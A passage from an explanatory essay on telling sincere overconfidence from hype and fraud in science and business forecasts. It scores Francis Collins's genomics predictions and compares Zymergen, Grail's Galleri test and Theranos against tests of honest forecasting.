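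Collins gave dates but not probabilities, so scoring him requires a guess about how confident he was. If he was 70% sure each time, the six predictions on his slide would score 0.09 by his own marking. Adding four failed forecasts from 2003 (gene-based drugs for three diseases, and a transformation of mental health care) would worsen his score to 0.25, the same as if he had given every forecast a 50% chance. The score also depends on which forecasts are counted.

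### Four cases, and where the tests fail

| Test | Collins's predictions | Zymergen | Galleri | Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public estimates match | No sign of a difference | No | No sign of a hidden estimate | No |
| Odds, dates and denominators | Many dates, no odds | Precise figures on assumptions that investors couldn't see | Accurate figures, some easy to misread | Precise figures that were false |
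| Kind of evidence | Sound genetics, but effect sizes unknown | Failed sales attempts in the largest markets | Good on accuracy, none on saving lives | Tests with known problems |
| Prompt bad news | Admitted modest results in 2010 | No | Yes, with the emphasis on better results | No |
| Claim after failure | Scored a favourable list | Withdrew its forecast | Stressed stage IV and later rounds | Company closed |
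| Most likely explanation | Sincere overconfidence | Negligence, possibly worse | Selective emphasis | Fraud |

The tests clearly separate Theranos from Collins, but they are less useful before the results are in, when people need them most. An investor in April 2021 could not have seen the estimate by Zymergen's sales team, which the SEC published more than three years later, but could have noticed that the company was claiming a billion-dollar market for a product with no sales.

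Honest people can also fail the tests. A scientist working on something entirely new may have no sensible odds to give. Researchers running a trial often have good reason to keep early results confidential, as with Galleri's first year, because people who hear them may change their behaviour and spoil the comparison. A dishonest company that knows investors like to see odds and dates can pass the tests by inventing them.

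Hype is hardest to detect when the people behind it are sincere, because their private and public estimates match. Many candidate-gene researchers published their data, stated their sample sizes and believed their results, yet most of their findings were false. Sincere believers may also report bad news promptly and then explain it away. If claims given a 90% chance come true only 10% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.73 whether the forecaster believed the 90% or privately thought 10%.

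Honest overestimates are common among people who make promises about a new technology, because applicants who overestimate their own project are more likely to win funding. Applicants who believe their claims have nothing to hide, so they are probably also more persuasive than those who lie.

Checking how often similar claims have proved true, and asking the speaker before the results arrive what would count as failure, both work even when the speaker is sincere, because neither depends on judging character. Grail, for example, agreed in advance that its British trial would be judged on late-stage cancer. The company still found encouraging patterns in the data afterwards, but outsiders could see that the test had missed its target.
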